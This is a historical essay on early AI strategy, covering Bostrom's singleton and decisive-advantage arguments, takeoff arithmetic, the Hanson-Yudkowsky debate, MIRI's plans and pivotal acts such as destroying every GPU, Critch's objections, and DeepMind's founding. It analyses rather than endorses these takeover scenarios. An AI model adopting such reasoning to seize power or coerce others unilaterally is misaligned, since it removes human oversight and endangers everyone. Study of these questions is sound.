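# The plan for one decisive AI project and the race between laboratories that followed

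## Why early AI strategists expected one project to decide the outcome

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do. Between about 2000 and the mid-2010s, when nobody was close to building it, a small circle of philosophers, programmers and bloggers tried to work out what would happen once it was built. Many of them concluded that a single project would get there first and that its lead would determine everyone else's future. They therefore planned to build that project, join it, or at least get its leaders to listen. In 2026, several well-funded companies are instead competing closely to build AGI, and three of them (DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic) had founders who gave the dangers of AI as a reason for starting a laboratory.

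The plans make little sense without the argument behind them, which needs two pieces of vocabulary and a bit of arithmetic.

### Singletons and decisive strategic advantage

In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) used the word "singleton" for a world order with a single decision-making agency at its highest level. Such an agency can prevent any threat to its own supremacy, internal or external, and it controls the major features of its domain, including taxes and territory. A democratic world republic would qualify, as would a world dictatorship, a superintelligent machine too powerful for anyone to thwart, or even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced on one another. People inside a singleton could still pursue their own ends, as they do in a liberal democracy.

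A singleton is attractive because it can solve coordination problems that independent powers may never solve among themselves. Bostrom's first example was arms races, which are costly even when no war follows. He also listed a race to colonise space that burns up the resources everyone is racing for, evolutionary pressures that lead a population to a horrible outcome, and a state or clique that gains a decisive technological lead and uses it against the rest of humanity. The last example is a little odd, because the clique might itself become a singleton, but his point was that a singleton set up beforehand could have shared the benefits more fairly.

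Bostrom acknowledged that with a singleton, "all the eggs are in one basket." When a single country goes bad, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake or invade it, and better ideas can arrive from abroad. A bad singleton has no neighbours, and good enough surveillance might keep it in place for ever. Bostrom still thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. Part of his reason was the historical trend from bands to chiefdoms, city-states, nation states and multinational bodies, which he extended into the future. He also named a breakthrough in AI as one possible route, since whoever held a decisive lead could use it to stop others catching up.

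Nine years later, in *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called that kind of lead a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. The holder might not use it that way.

### How a small lead could become an uncatchable one

An AI that is good enough at building AI can help build its own successor. An "intelligence explosion" is the rapid rise in capability that follows if this loop starts. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who did more than anyone to promote the idea among his contemporaries, traced it in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) to a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good.

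Bostrom wrote the loop as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled design effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first, nearly all the effort comes from the project's staff and the outside world. At some point, which Nick Bostrom called the crossover, the system contributes more than everyone else combined. From then on, each gain in capability adds to the effort that produces the next one.

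How fast this goes depends on recalcitrance. If recalcitrance stays constant, growth is exponential. If it falls as the system improves, growth is faster than exponential. In Bostrom's example, recalcitrance is 1/I, where I is the system's intelligence, and outsiders supply a constant effort c. Before the system contributes anything, dI/dt = cI, with c set so that capability doubles every 18 months. Once the system adds its own effort, the equation becomes dI/dt = (c + I)I. The first doubling after the crossover takes 7.5 months. Capability has grown a thousandfold just before 18 months after the crossover, and at 18 months the equation gives an infinite value. Bostrom didn't take that result literally, because physical limits would take effect sooner, and he offered the example only as an illustration.

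Bostrom gave several reasons why a machine might be easy to improve just as it reached human level. Its owners could run more copies on more computers, and for only a million dollars they could scale up a program that ran on one PC by a factor of thousands. One missing insight might have held the whole field back, so finding it would take a system from below human level to well above. And a machine that could read with the understanding of a ten-year-old, but at computer speed, could master the Library of Congress in a few weeks. This last example is dated, because language models take in a large part of the internet during their first training and so won't have a vast store of unread text to learn from when they reach human level.

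The "takeoff" is the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond the combined intellect of humanity. Bostrom called it fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. In an earlier paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, he had written that it might take only days. By 2014 he thought a slow takeoff was less likely than a fast or moderate one, but he did not rule it out.

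### A six-month lead at three speeds

The number of projects that can win depends sharply on takeoff speed. If takeoff takes days, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second one starts. If it takes decades, many projects will go through it at the same time, and none will ever be far enough ahead to dictate to the others.

Suppose two projects follow the same path, with the follower always six months behind. If the leader's capability has doubled n times in the last six months, it is now 2^n times the follower's.

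| Capability doubles every | Doublings in six months | Leader's capability relative to follower's |
|---|---|---|
| year | 0.5 | 1.4 times |
| month | 6 | 64 times |
| week | 26 | about 67 million times |

The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has a unit in which general capability doubles, and nobody knows what being 64 times as capable would let a project do. The lead is six months in every row, and the leader is equally clever and careful in each; only the doubling time differs. At a yearly doubling, the leader has the sort of advantage that is common among companies in ordinary industries. At a weekly doubling, the ratio is so large that the exact figure means almost nothing, and it can fairly be read as "the leader can do what it likes".

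One project can pull far ahead even if the takeoff starts slowly. Bostrom imagined a takeoff that lasts a year, with nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead would finish three months before its rival reached the crossover. He compared the two projects to cyclists on a hill, where the gap widens as the leader goes over the top. The gap also widens when his equation is applied to both projects. With a six-month lead, the front-runner is about 1.3 times as capable as its rival when it reaches its own crossover, and a little over twice as capable a year later. Less than six months after that, it is around 260 times as capable.

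It is reasonable to assume that the leading project would be six months ahead. Bostrom looked at six strategic technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union competed to develop, and put the gap between leader and runner-up at very roughly 49 months for the fission bomb, 36 for the fusion bomb, 4 for launching a satellite, 1 for launching a person, 4 for the intercontinental missile and 60 for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. Most of the gaps were between a few months and a few years, even though the runner-up often had help from spies and published research.

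The last step in the argument is that the leader shuts the others out. It could stop its own leaks, sabotage its competitors or disable them. The precedent Bostrom discussed tends to weaken the argument, at least when people are in charge. Between 1945 and 1949 the United States was the only nuclear power, and in theory it could have threatened to bomb any country that started a nuclear programme. Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both argued for something of the kind. In 1946 the American government instead proposed the Baruch plan, which would have put nuclear technology under an international agency. Stalin rejected it because the Soviet Union and its allies could easily be outvoted, and the arms race went ahead.

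Bostrom argued that human groups hold back from seizing power because they have scruples, dislike large gambles, and fear that their fellow conspirators will turn on them next, and because conquest is deadly and expensive. He thought most of these restraints would have less effect on a superintelligent machine. Conquest would be less deadly and expensive for anyone with a large enough lead, such as a country that could disarm every other at the press of a button without hurting anyone. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, a commentary on a recent AI forecast, still makes the comparison with nuclear weapons, treating superintelligence as a similarly decisive advantage. People later gave the name "pivotal act" to a more limited use of a lead, preventing anyone else from building a catastrophic AI.

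### Hanson's objection: innovations leak

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, thought this picture got innovation wrong. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the blog posts in which he and Yudkowsky argued about it in late 2008. "Foom" was the nickname for what Yudkowsky expected. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later attempt to score the debate, quotes Yudkowsky's claim that at some point there would be a fast and local rise in capability, over weeks or hours, that left one AI able to produce in a short time what would take humans decades. Whether there would be one winner or many depends as much on the rise being local, meaning that it happens in one place, as on its being fast.

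Hanson opened with an imaginary company called UberTool, which uses each generation of its tools to make the next and keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are so low that it can enter and dominate most industries. He asked what it would take to convince an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance.

Hanson then gave the real example of Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to use computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. Engelbart saw further ahead than almost anyone, and in 1968 his group showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If tools that improve tools could put a small team far ahead of the rest of the world, Engelbart's team should have been the one. But by the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and his people had dispersed. Hanson concluded that a few big insights, even correct ones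 held years early, don't get a group very far. Most tools also need thousands of small insights, which accumulate slowly across a large community of people who build and use them.

Hanson argued that the best competitor pulls far ahead if each win helps with the next, or if quality depends on a few crucial design choices. The field stays close if firms depend on one another for inputs, share technical standards and can see what their rivals are doing. In his reading of history, the origin of life was winner-take-all, since one form seems to have eliminated every trace of the others, while the gains from farming and industry spread much more evenly. He attributed this change mainly to information leaking more easily, and he expected that trend to continue. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes his forecast as gradual change like the Industrial Revolution,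 with various people improving various technologies and each improvement giving others a place to start.

Yudkowsky agreed that these factors mattered and added others, chiefly "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes its own input. A computer mouse makes a programmer slightly quicker, whereas a better AI designer can immediately go back to designing AI. He used recursivity and the way advantages compound to explain why human brains had taken over the planet and Engelbart's laboratory had not. He also doubted that AI projects would leak as freely as Engelbart's did, because scientists who want roughly the same things share their results, but competitors who think they are pursuing the Holy Grail have good reason not to. Hanson was not persuaded that AIs had more cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools.

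Hanson and Yudkowsky had no advanced AI to study, so they were mostly arguing about which part of the past to extrapolate from. Still, the table above gives some idea of why their disagreement matters. Leaks shorten the leader's lead but don't change how fast capability doubles. If leaks cut the lead from six months to four weeks, the gap practically vanishes when capability doubles every year, but the leader is still 16 times as capable when it doubles every week. Leaks can keep the field level only if ideas spread faster than capability doubles. Hanson's history gives good reason to expect that if progress takes years, but much less reason if Yudkowsky was right that it takes weeks.

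### How big a jump would a small team need?

Many early strategists envisaged a project smaller than a national programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which starts with a large share of the world's relevant talent. Yudkowsky expected AI to come from a small group rather than from a large industry. Bostrom was less sure. He thought it might take a very large research programme, but if the final step depended on getting a few basic principles right, a small team or even one person might manage it, especially if earlier work was in the open literature.

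In October 2014, members of LessWrong, a discussion site popular with people worried about AI, read Nick Bostrom's chapter on decisive strategic advantage together. KatjaGrace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, summarised the chapter for the group and included a dissent by the AI researcher Paul Christiano. Christiano argued that the rest of the world normally overtakes small groups with a new technology, because it is so much larger and does research too. The groups usually sell or lease the technology before that happens, since it is worth more when more people use it. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he called conceivable but unlikely.

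A commenter, diegocaleiro, thought Christiano had set the bar too high. He argued that a project doesn't need to out-produce the world if it can defeat the world's armies or steal wealth faster than others create it. Christiano answered that even a 10,000-fold jump would leave the team with only a modest fraction of world output, and a 1,000-fold jump would leave it smaller than the world's militaries. (A billion dollars would become ten trillion in the first case and one trillion in the second.) He didn't expect theft to favour the AI project either, because he thought a suddenly dominant firm was much more likely to have its assets confiscated than to rob everyone else and get away with it. The route he took most seriously was an abrupt change in what counts as valuable, so that a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources suddenly has 90 per cent because AI research has become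 the only thing that matters.

KatjaGrace raised two further doubts. The first was that before the crossover, most of the leading system's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is improving at a similar rate. The second was that AI could become far more capable than all of humanity without giving anyone a decisive advantage if many parties owned copies of it, which she noted is what usually happens with new technologies.

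Christiano accepted that a very fast change in AI capability, especially one that surprised the world, would give somebody a decisive strategic advantage. Without such a change, he saw little reason to think AI was exceptional. He therefore disagreed with those who expected a single winner about whether to expect a fast takeoff.

Strategists also had a reason to plan around a small project even if they didn't think it the most likely winner. Bostrom observed that private individuals have the most influence over the outcome when states and other big players are paying no attention. Activists who want the greatest expected impact might therefore concentrate on those cases, even if they believe the big players will probably end up in charge. This reasoning is sound but limited, because activists can also try to change how much attention the big players pay, as Katja Grace remarked. It also makes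 the early plans a poor guide to which outcome strategists thought most likely.

### Will win, should win, should be us

People who discuss these plans often treat three claims as one: that one project will win, that one should win, and that *we* should be that project. The claims rest on different evidence, and a person can believe any one without the others.

The forecast that one project will win depends on how fast takeoff goes, how long the leads are and how quickly ideas leak, and it could turn out to be wrong. Bostrom's belief in an eventual singleton is a much weaker claim, because a singleton could come about by treaty or by a slow convergence of values, without any AI project winning.

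Whether one project should win is a judgement about which danger is worse, an arms race among several powers or a single power that goes bad. A strategist could expect a single winner and dread it, or could want a single project, see no chance of it happening unaided, and so work for an agreement between governments. Bostrom discussed a joint international project of this sort and thought the security stakes would make it hard to arrange. He also said that whether a singleton would be desirable depends on what kind it is and on how life would go in a multipolar world, one with several powers of comparable strength.

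A group that plans to be the decisive project relies on premises that the argument about takeoff doesn't supply. It must have a real chance of coming first and be likely to handle the result better than whoever would otherwise have won. Its entry must not make the others hurry. It must also keep control of what it builds, although Bostrom expected governments to try to nationalise any project on their territory that looked close to takeoff. The plan also depends heavily on the forecast that one project will win. If that forecast is right, a careful group that gets there first may settle the outcome, but if it is wrong, the group can do everything it set out to do and still end up as one more competitor.

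## The Machine Intelligence Research Institute: building the first aligned AI to end the danger

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, began with a plan to build the decisive AI itself. It later gave up that plan and hoped some other careful project would succeed. Since 2023 it has asked governments to stop everyone from building it. MIRI was never large, with a budget of about $1.9 million in 2017, but its staff worked out what a single project would have to do in enough detail that critics could say exactly where they disagreed.

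### From fast AI to friendly AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the institute in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. MIRI (2024) recalled in its *2024 Mission and Strategy Update* that the original goal was to reach smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. The founders assumed that anything more intelligent than humans would be more moral. If so, it would hardly matter who built the AI, and a race to build it would be good.

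Yudkowsky dropped the assumption when he started looking into how to make an AI good. In his essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he described looking back in late 2002 at his 1997 AI proposals and realising how wrong he had been. The institute turned to safety around 2003. Yudkowsky called the problem "Friendly AI", and most people now call it alignment.

A group that expects its AI to settle the future has to decide what the AI should aim at. In 2004, Yudkowsky proposed Coherent Extrapolated Volition as the goal. The AI would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished they were, and it would act where those wishes agreed, rather than follow its programmers' opinions or what people currently say they want. An AI that did this would have been a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

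One of Yudkowsky's reasons for the proposal was to reduce conflict over the first AI. If the AI serves whoever writes its goal, everyone has a reason to fight over who writes it. A goal that draws on all of humanity gives rival groups less to fight about. But this only works if the rivals believe the programmers will install that goal, and outsiders would have had little way of checking.

MIRI spent roughly 2006 to 2012 building communities of people interested in reasoning well and in existential risk (the risk of human extinction or of something comparably bad and permanent). From 2013 it concentrated on mathematical research into how an ideal reasoner would work, and on helping the young field of alignment start well. At some point its staff stopped expecting the first AGI to pursue a goal for the whole world, and began to favour a more limited system that would carry out particular tasks.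 A reader later complained that MIRI had never explained the switch. The best explanation is in the strategy it published in 2017.

### The 2017 strategy

In a December fundraising post, MIRI (2017) started from a good long-run outcome and kept asking what would most likely have come just before it. The resulting chain, in slightly condensed form, runs backwards in time:

1. Humanity works out what sort of long-run future it wants and brings it about.
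2. To do that without rushing into mistakes, it needs a stable period.
3. Before the stable period can begin, somebody has to end the "acute risk period", in which AGI has a significant chance of causing an existential catastrophe.
4. Ending it takes some new technology, and AGI will probably arrive before anything else that could do the job.
5. A project therefore uses AGI to automate a small set of science and engineering tasks, just enough to end the danger.
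6. For that it needs a "minimal aligned AGI", an aligned system with no more capability than those tasks require.
7. The project needs a lead over its competitors and a thorough understanding of how its system works.
8. Well before then, leading researchers need to choose approaches to AGI that people can understand and align.

MIRI wanted the first AGI to be a limited system, used only to gain time. It thought that anyone who tries to lock in the best possible future under time pressure will probably get it catastrophically wrong. A limited system would also be easier to align, because every further capability is one more thing for the developers to get right, and MIRI expected alignment to be hard even without them.

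In *Two clarifications about "Strategic Background"*, Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained that developers of a "minimal aligned" system should keep its capabilities to a minimum and over-engineer it for safety, so that it would fail safely even if it turned out much smarter than they intended. He was correcting some readers who took the phrase to mean "minimally aligned", as if developers could do the bare minimum of safety work and go ahead.

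The leading project needed tight security and had to keep its research private. Everyone in its chain of command had to understand how dangerous the work was, and non-technical managers could not object if the technical leaders decided to delete the code or abandon the project. It needed enough money and staff, and its members needed a commitment to the common good and the humility not to carry out every idea that sounded good. Its lead had to be long enough to allow substantial time for safety work. MIRI did not believe that any existing project met all these conditions. Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*, written in November 2017, introduces the subject with the Italian general Luigi Cadorna, who lost hundreds of thousands of men in frontal assaults on trenches with barbed wire and machine guns. Yudkowsky used the example to show that people are slow to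 give up old methods when they face a new kind of problem.

The secrecy would have partly answered Hanson's objection that innovations leak, because a project that publishes nothing and guards its computers well should keep its lead for longer. But secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether the project is as careful as it claims, and rivals who can't tell have good reason to keep developing their own AI.

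At least two people also read the list as MIRI's own plan. Bensinger replied that it described what MIRI would be least surprised to see happen if things went well, and that MIRI was "not trying to develop AGI". MIRI was working on the last item, helping future developers to choose designs that they could align. The builder might be anything from a small Silicon Valley start-up to a large multinational collaboration. So by 2017 MIRI still thought that one careful project should build AGI first, but it no longer claimed that it should be that project. MIRI had assumed a good outcome and worked out the most likely route to it, so the list was not a forecast that things would go well.

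### Why one safe AGI would not be enough

The action that ends the acute risk period is the standard example of a "pivotal act". *Pivotal act*, an entry in the online alignment reference work Arbital, defines the term as an action that will make a large positive difference a billion years from now. The term once covered catastrophes too, but by late 2021 researchers were using it only for events that ensure a good outcome or make one much more likely.

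Arbital's analogy is a dealer drawing cards from a deck in which a red ace is a superintelligence that turns out well and a black ace is one that turns out badly. The dealer continues until an ace appears or some other card stops the dealing. A card that changed the share of red aces from 10 to 90 per cent would count as pivotal, but one that raised the chance of a red ace from 50 to 51 per cent would not, though it would be very welcome. The standard was deliberately strict because people can claim some roundabout benefit to AI safety for almost any research, including a paper on robotic lorries and unemployment.

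Yudkowsky (2022), in *AGI Ruin*, gave the fullest argument that the first project with an aligned AGI would have to carry out such an act. Even if a laboratory built an AGI that did what its builders intended and harmed nobody, other groups could still build dangerous ones. Chips are everywhere and knowledge of the algorithms keeps spreading, so Yudkowsky guessed that two years after the leader became able to destroy the world, five others would be able to as well. Over time, groups with less and less computing power would reach the same point. An agreement among all the largest developers to hold back would only delay the problem, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped worldwide.

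Yudkowsky argued that the laboratory could not end the danger by keeping its AGI too weak to be dangerous. He compared such an AGI to a sponge, which is very safe but does not stop a less careful competitor from catching up six months later. The AGI would have to do something large enough to stop every other group.

Yudkowsky then asked whether a "pivotal weak act" might be enough. This would be something that a harmless AI could do, that people couldn't do today without AI, and that would prevent any other AGI from destroying the world a year later. He argued that nothing fits this description. Stopping everyone else from building a dangerous AGI takes a great deal of power, since many of them do not want to stop, and an AI with that much power would not be weak enough to be safe. He thought that having a language model improve public debate, for example, would be pleasant but would not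 stop the other projects.

Yudkowsky used the destruction of every GPU, the kind of chip that developers use to train AI, as a stand-in for the real act. He said he did not advocate it. He chose it as a mild overestimate of how powerful the act would have to be, so that people proposing an alignment method could ask whether the method would work on an AI capable of destroying every GPU.

The act has to be powerful, so the AI that performs it has to be dangerous. Its builders must run a system that could kill everyone and rely on having designed it not to, which Yudkowsky compared to keeping a nuclear core from melting down. They also can't let the system practise the act. A system usually learns a skill through a huge number of attempts, but people would notice repeated failed attempts to disable the world's chips. The alignment that developers achieve in safe training therefore has to carry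 over, the first time, to a dangerous situation that the system has never been in. Competitors set the deadline, which Yudkowsky put at between six months and three years.

Much of this is persuasive if one assumes that nobody else, governments included, will stop the later groups, and that a single unsafe AGI could destroy the world even though safe ones already exist. The second assumption is plausible if the unsafe AGI can become far more capable than everything around it within days, but less so if takeoff lasts years and it faces many aligned systems with more computing power and a head start. The claim that no weak act exists also rests partly on a small community's failure to think of one, which is evidence but not proof.

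Not every act on Arbital's list involves stopping other people by force, as destroying the world's chips would. In one, an AGI would copy the minds of fifty human researchers into computers and run them 10,000 times faster than normal. Each would get about 27 years of thinking time per day, which would give them a good chance of solving alignment before anyone else built a dangerous AGI. Yudkowsky's argument probably still applies, because an AI able to copy a human mind would hardly be weak.

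### Critch's objections

The AI researcher Andrew Critch agreed that AGI could cause human extinction, and that one careful project would not protect the world if others carried on. He also thought Yudkowsky was right about weak acts. But in two posts in 2022, he rejected the conclusion that an AGI developer should plan to shut down the others by force. He had met at least a dozen people who seriously believed that it should, though he said that DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic did not appear to believe this.

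Critch mainly argued that the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. Staff move between companies, so other laboratories will eventually learn that a competitor intends to destroy their hardware. They will fear for their property and perhaps for their lives, in case the operation goes wrong, and they will conclude that the winner takes everything. Both would speed up the race by giving these laboratories reason to hurry and take more risks, perhaps to carry out a pivotal act of their own.

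The plan is also bad for the group that adopts it. It needs employees who are willing to break into other people's property for the greater good, and the head of the company would have to wonder whether one of them might someday leave with a copy of the AGI and use it against the company for the same reason. An "us against the world" attitude is hard to keep up as a team grows, because new people arrive who don't share it and the older staff start to distrust them. If the group does get a powerful AGI, it will feel pressure to act before somebody stops it, which is a bad state of mind for taking an irreversible step with an untested system.

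Critch also argued that even if somebody has to stop the later projects, it does not follow that the first AGI developer has to do it alone. A company will probably develop other surprising capabilities long before it has AGI. It can show these to influential people who had not believed in them, and those people can help to bring in regulation. Critch supported humanity having some emergency means of disabling hardware that was running a dangerous AI, but he didn't want AGI developers to be the ones planning it.

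Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, proposed that many institutions bring about the change together. His example was a much more secure internet with a network of devices that could physically shut down equipment running rogue AI. This would be a "pivotal act" if one institution imposed it on the world, but a "pivotal process" if several companies designed and built the parts and various countries installed them in their own territory. He thought the process would be safer, because it would not change the whole world at once. He also thought it would be easier, because nobody would alarm others by planning to transform the world alone, though he did not predict that humanity would manage it.

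### The replies

Yudkowsky replied that the example seemed mild only because it was vague. Somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world, and he asked who that would be, what would happen to countries that refused, and who would control the people enforcing the rules. He said he had talked about destroying all the GPUs in order to be frank about how frightening these things are. This is a good reply to the example, because a system that can shut down any computer on Earth involves a lot of coercion, whether one company runs it or forty governments do. But it does not answer Critch's first objection, which was about how competitors react when one of them intends to do the coercing.

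John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, doubted that demonstrations would lead to regulation. He pointed to gain-of-function research, in which biologists make pathogens more dangerous to study them. The world had not banned it, even though people know what a plague looks like, there were plenty of frightening demonstrations and ideas for rules, and no giant economic incentive stood in the way. Regulating AI would face such an incentive, and AI's worst problems are harder to see.

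Wentworth also said that Critch had listed the drawbacks of acting alone without comparing them to the difficulty of getting governments to act together. Critch answered that Wentworth was still judging the act itself and ignoring how the intention to carry it out would affect the world beforehand. Wentworth understood the argument but still believed that aiming for a unilateral act made success several orders of magnitude more likely, even after allowing for other players' reactions. He was right to ask for a comparison, but he gave no calculation for his own estimate, so the discussion ended without a way to weigh the difficulties of the two approaches against each other.

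Another commenter asked what the laboratory was supposed to do the next day. Every government would regard it as an enemy, and countries would rebuild the chip factories in an even more hostile atmosphere. To make the result last, the laboratory would need an AI that could hold off the world's armies, and it would more or less have to become the government. A defender of pivotal acts agreed that destroying the chips once would not be enough and offered some alternatives that he said were not meant to be realistic. MIRI had hoped that a limited AI would be easier to align than one that could run the world, but much of that advantage disappears if the limited AI has to be able to run the world anyway.

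Some of the disagreement was about whether people should discuss such acts at all. One commenter thought Critch was using "safer" in two senses. A project that refuses to attempt a pivotal act is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but the world may still be more likely to suffer one. The commenter did not want the idea to become shameful, because if such an act proved necessary, somebody would then attempt it in a hurry, without years of careful thought behind it. Another commenter replied that the concept of a pivotal act makes people overlook small changes that might add up, such as a policy that persuaded a fifth of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. Arbital's definition does exclude most such changes. Whether that is a fault depends on how likely disaster is without a drastic step and on whether AI capability advances gradually enough for small steps to work, and the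 two sides disagreed about both.

One proposed compromise was that nobody should found a company in order to carry out a pivotal act, but a careful team that finds itself able to carry one out should do so. Its proponent thought this need not cause a race among well-meaning teams, since each should be happy for another to succeed first. The compromise depends on the teams agreeing about which of them are well-meaning and careful, which is hard for competitors to do.

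Critch's account of the plan's drawbacks holds up fairly well against these replies. His opponents mostly said that the drawbacks were worth accepting, and none of them showed that rivals would stay calm. But his account is still a prediction, because he had no example of a laboratory that adopted the plan and frightened the others. His claim that a distributed process would be easier is weaker, since he never described one in enough detail for anyone to judge. Yudkowsky's argument that a lone project would need a very powerful AI also holds up, and Critch himself gave it as a reason not to want a lone project to try.

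### From alignment research to an international halt

In 2017 MIRI started a new programme of alignment research that involved more engineering than before. In December 2020 Nate Soares, its executive director at the time, wrote that the effort had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. They spent the next two years looking for a better plan and writing up their views, and *AGI Ruin* dates from this period.

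In 2023 MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities. Malo Bourgon, its new chief executive, explained in the 2024 strategy update that MIRI wanted the major governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understood it far better and could keep it away from malicious or careless actors. If governments weren't ready for that, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to shut down a dangerous project or the whole field later. In its *2024 Communications Strategy*, MIRI (2024) stated its aim more bluntly as convincing the major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide.

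Bourgon gave two main reasons. The first was that MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time. Neither MIRI nor anyone else had made much of the necessary progress, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had led some MIRI staff to think that dangerous AGI might need few or no further advances. In an autumn 2023 poll of MIRI's researchers, in which most took part, the median estimate was that AGI was nine years away. The second reason was that the public and policymakers had responded better than expected. Yudkowsky's *TIME* article calling for a moratorium had been the magazine's most-read page for a week, and the heads of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* gave the same two reasons.

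Bourgon's list did not include competition between laboratories, probably because that part of the problem was not new. He wrote that MIRI had previously put more hope in using aligned AI to deal with the spread of AGI, because the difficulties of an international agreement were so obvious. Both plans thus addressed the same danger, the spread of AGI to many builders, but MIRI had changed its view of which plan had a chance. Bourgon still considered the policy work very unlikely to succeed, though more likely than anything else he knew of. His colleague Lisa Thiergart disagreed in a footnote. She thought MIRI's real advantage was in research, and that in the next one to three years it would achieve more by influencing decision-makers in the laboratories than by hoping for major regulation.

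The new plan resembles Critch's pivotal process in that several states would act together, in public, and no AGI developer would have to attack another. The questions that Yudkowsky put to Critch also apply to it, because an agreement to halt AI everywhere needs somebody to monitor large collections of chips and consequences for a country that refuses. MIRI accepts this and has asked for an agreement with real powers of enforcement. A halt would still be difficult for governments to achieve, but it wouldn't require a small company to align a dangerous AI and then hold off the rest of the world.

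Yudkowsky and Soares made the case for a halt to a general audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, part of the book's online supplement, argues against the idea that careful people should get ahead of careless ones. It says that a careful laboratory that won the race would produce the same disaster, however good its intentions, because nobody knows how to give an AI the preferences its builders want. In 2000 the institute had thought it hardly mattered who built the first superhuman AI because any such AI would be good, and by 2025 its leaders thought it didn't matter because any such AI, built with anything like current methods, would kill everyone. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all believed instead that it matters a great deal who gets there first.

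## DeepMind: one laboratory to build general AI for everyone

DeepMind has probably come closer than anyone else to carrying out the single-project plan. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded it in London in 2010, when hardly anyone else was trying to build AGI. They thought from the start that the technology could be disastrous, and Hassabis hoped that one laboratory could build it on behalf of everyone. By the end of 2015 DeepMind belonged to Google, and two people who had attended its first safety board meeting were backing a competitor.

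Much of what outsiders know about the plan comes from the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who wrote a biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), and discussed it in several interviews.

### A secluded centre for the best scientists

According to Mallaby, Hassabis never belonged to the Singularity movement, whose members expected AI to overtake human intelligence and transform the world. But he shared their assumption that a "singleton" gave the best chance of safe AI. Mallaby uses the word more loosely than Bostrom did, to mean one laboratory with no serious rivals.

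Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists at a secluded research centre to work only on safe superintelligence. The idea came up in conversation occasionally over the years. Mallaby traces it partly to the Manhattan Project's camp in New Mexico and partly to *Ender's Game*, a novel about a gifted boy who trains on a space station to defend humanity against aliens. Hassabis identified strongly with the boy.

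He was also open about the nuclear comparison. At an event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows’ Book Launch Series*, Mallaby recalled Hassabis's delight that DeepMind's first office was near the pedestrian crossing where the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. In Mallaby's retelling, Hassabis thought the location was perfect because "we are the new Manhattan Project." But a wartime government had funded the original project and kept it secret, whereas Hassabis had to persuade people to join him and could not stop anyone from competing.

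Mallaby told the podcast Faster, Please!, in *My interview with Sebastian Mallaby, author of 'The Infinity Machine'*, that the idea of a single laboratory seems "crazy" in retrospect but came naturally in 2010. AI could not then recognise a photograph of a cat. All the world's strong believers in AI could fit into one conference in San Francisco, and they felt like a single community.

But the community was small because AI didn't work, and Hassabis intended to make it work. Every success would show people with far more money that the field was worth entering. He therefore needed to get far ahead before they noticed, or persuade them to support his laboratory instead of starting their own.

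### Where the first money came from

Hassabis and Legg met at a lecture on AI safety, Mallaby told Yascha Mounk in *Sebastian Mallaby on AI Safety and the Race for Superintelligence*. Suleyman had dropped out of Oxford and set up a helpline for young Muslims.

Hassabis had already started a games studio, Elixir, which failed because he demanded more from his engineers than they could deliver. He had also found it hard to raise money in London, where one financier took him to lunch, gave him a lot to drink and offered him a job as a currency trader. So he went to California to raise money for DeepMind.

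In 2010 Hassabis attended the Singularity Summit in San Francisco, hoping to meet the venture capitalist Peter Thiel. Thiel was a strong chess player, so Hassabis talked to him about the balance between the bishop and the knight and didn't mention the company. Thiel invited him to his house the next day, where Hassabis pitched the company. Thiel put in $2 million for half of DeepMind, which valued it at $4 million. Mallaby considers this laughably small, but Hassabis had no other investor willing to back an AI company whose first product was more than a decade away.

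DeepMind found its first investor, Thiel, through a conference for people who worried about AI, or at least took its power seriously. Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute had helped create this circle. According to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people, Yudkowsky hosted the conference and Thiel funded it. The two had appeared on a panel together at the 2009 summit. In its coverage of the event, the magazine The New Atlantis reported Thiel's remark that once he had found out about the Singularity, it was natural to get on board and "save the world."

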